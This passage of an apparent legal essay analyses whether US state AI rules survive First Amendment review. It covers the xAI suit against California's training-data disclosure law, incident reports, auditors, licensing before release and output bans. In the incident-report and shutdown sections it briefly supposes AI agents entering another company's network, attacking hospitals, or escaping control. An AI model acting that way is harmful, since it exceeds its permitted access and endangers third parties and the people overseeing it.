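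xAI is now testing how this reasoning applies to AI. Another California law, AB 2013, makes developers post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a generative model, covering 12 topics that include the sources, the amount, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

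On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his main arguments. He classed the required summaries of training data as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, a buyer may want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to steer the models' opinions by exposing their sources. Bernal replied that nothing in the statute suggested a plan to regulate or censor models. The language about bias that xAI relied on came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

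The state's win was limited. Bernal thought the disclosures might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* mostly to misleading advertisements. He also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end. Evidence might show that the summaries are too vague to help customers or that the state asked for more than it needed, but xAI had not yet supplied that evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes a passage criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

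On appeal, xAI asks the court to apply strict scrutiny and argues that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The court had not published a decision by November 28, and developers must still comply with the law.

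Forrest asked the right question. The 12 topics are mostly things a company can look up, but the list is open-ended. If the state can make companies disclose anything a customer might want to know, the commercial-speech test sets hardly any limit. The climate cases offer one way to set a limit, by separating what a company can measure, such as its own fuel use, from what is partly a forecast, such as its climate risk. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

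### Safety plans and incident reports

SB 53 and the RAISE Act include requirements on both sides of that line. A developer that publishes its own safety framework is disclosing an existing policy, which the *X Corp.* judges seemed willing to allow. An assessment of catastrophic risk is closer to a forecast. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online services report on the risk that children would see harmful content, because the rule required them "to opine on and mitigate" that risk.

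A state could answer that companies had to judge other people's speech in the earlier reports, whereas these reports cover theft, weapons and loss of control. That answer works for stolen weights and runaway agents, but less well for weapons, where the danger is partly that the model will explain how to make or use them.

Bernal's reasoning also applies less well to safety plans than to training data. He stressed that customers can use the summaries to compare products, but the person most at risk from a nerve agent usually has no dealings with the company. The state would do better to defend the plans as the kind of safety information that *NIFLA* did not question, and to draft the requirements so that each company describes its own tests and thresholds without adopting the state's opinion of the danger.

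New York keeps incident reports out of its public records, so it can't claim that they inform consumers. It can compare them with the accident reports that airlines and drug makers file, which courts seldom treat as a speech question. Confidentiality doesn't guarantee lenient review, because the blocked California reports on children were confidential too. But a statement that an AI agent entered another company's network on a certain date is factual and hardly political. Because the reports are secret, researchers and customers learn nothing from them unless the state chooses to share what they contain.

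### Outside auditors

A duty to let an auditor examine a model mostly regulates conduct. It becomes compelled speech if the company must publish the auditor's conclusions as its own, so a statute should let the auditor publish them under the auditor's name and let the company reply. The Third Circuit's ruling on warrants suggests that a state should also let a company object to a judge before state inspectors enter its laboratory.

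Who pays the auditor matters more in practice. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has proposed that companies pay into a state-run fund instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). Two recent California laws provide for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors. In November the state's government also recommended mandatory testing by independent bodies throughout a model's development, though this is not law (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

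### Approval before release

The nearest precedent for a licence to release a model is film censorship. In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state conceded that they would have approved it, and convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It accepted that a state might require films to pass a censor first, but only with three safeguards:

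- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law does not protect it.
- Any restraint before the judge rules must be brief and must only preserve the status quo.
- The judge must decide promptly.

Maryland had left it to the exhibitor to sue. In the one earlier case on record, the first court ruling took four months and the appeal another two. Justice Brennan also worried about the censor's incentives, because "the censor's business is to censor". An AI licensing office would have the same bias toward restriction, because the public would blame it for a disaster caused by a model it had approved but would rarely notice a useful model it had delayed.

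*Freedman* does not apply to every permit. In 2002 the Court held that Chicago could require permits for large park events without these safeguards, because officials did not look at what anyone planned to say. The officials still needed clear standards, and applicants needed access to a court. A developer's licence would resemble the park permit if it depended only on whether the developer had secured its weights, and Maryland's film licence if it depended on reading a model's answers.

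The proposal in Anthropic's letter to Governor Newsom, as Stanciuc summarises it, resembles the *Freedman* procedure but does not require a licence. Independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The judge could then bar the company from releasing the model, using it internally or developing it further. If the state did nothing, the model could go ahead, so the burden falls on the government. OpenAI backed shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not such court orders.

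California's November recommendations would go further and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Freedman* allows a short restraint that preserves the status quo. A brief delay before release does that, but a shutdown after release takes the model away from people already using it. A court would probably still tolerate a shutdown for a few days in a real emergency, such as an AI agent attacking hospitals, if the state then had to prove its case.

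Time is the practical difficulty with requiring approval before release. A censor can watch a film in two hours, but testing a model can take weeks, and developers update their models often. If approval took four weeks and a company updated its model every four weeks, its customers would always be one version behind, including on security fixes. Any approval rule would have to exempt small changes and define which changes count as small.

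### When a conduct rule starts to name content

Suppose a state requires developers to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities. It then specifies that the test must include requests for nerve-agent instructions, and later forbids the release of any model that answers them. The final rule is an output ban, although it is written as a rule about testing and release. It might well survive strict scrutiny, because it would restrict little lawful speech. But by changing one word of the test, the legislature could apply the same rule to "extremist" or "misleading" answers, which would turn it into a licensing system for opinions.

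| Rule | Test it would probably face | A version that would turn it into an output rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Any reasonable ground, or intermediate scrutiny if a court applies the code cases | The model must pass a test of political balance |
| Security of weights | Any reasonable ground | Only makers of models that produce sexual images must comply |
| Incident reports | Lenient review if they are factual | The company must report every conversation that contains extremist views |
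| Published safety plans | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*; strict scrutiny if they demand opinions on disputed subjects | The plan must explain how the model limits misinformation |
| Outside audits | Any reasonable ground for access, with limits on inspections; the compelled-speech tests for anything the company must publish | The auditor must certify that the model's answers are responsible |
| Approval before release | *Freedman* if officials judge the output; otherwise clear standards and access to a court | Officials may refuse a model because it writes erotica |

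Minnesota's nudification law already regulates output, although the state describes it as a rule about a tool. The RAISE Act comes close to regulating output because it defines catastrophic risk partly by the help a model gives to weapon makers. It remains a safer rule about conduct because it requires developers to plan for that risk and report on it, and does not specify which answers the model may give.
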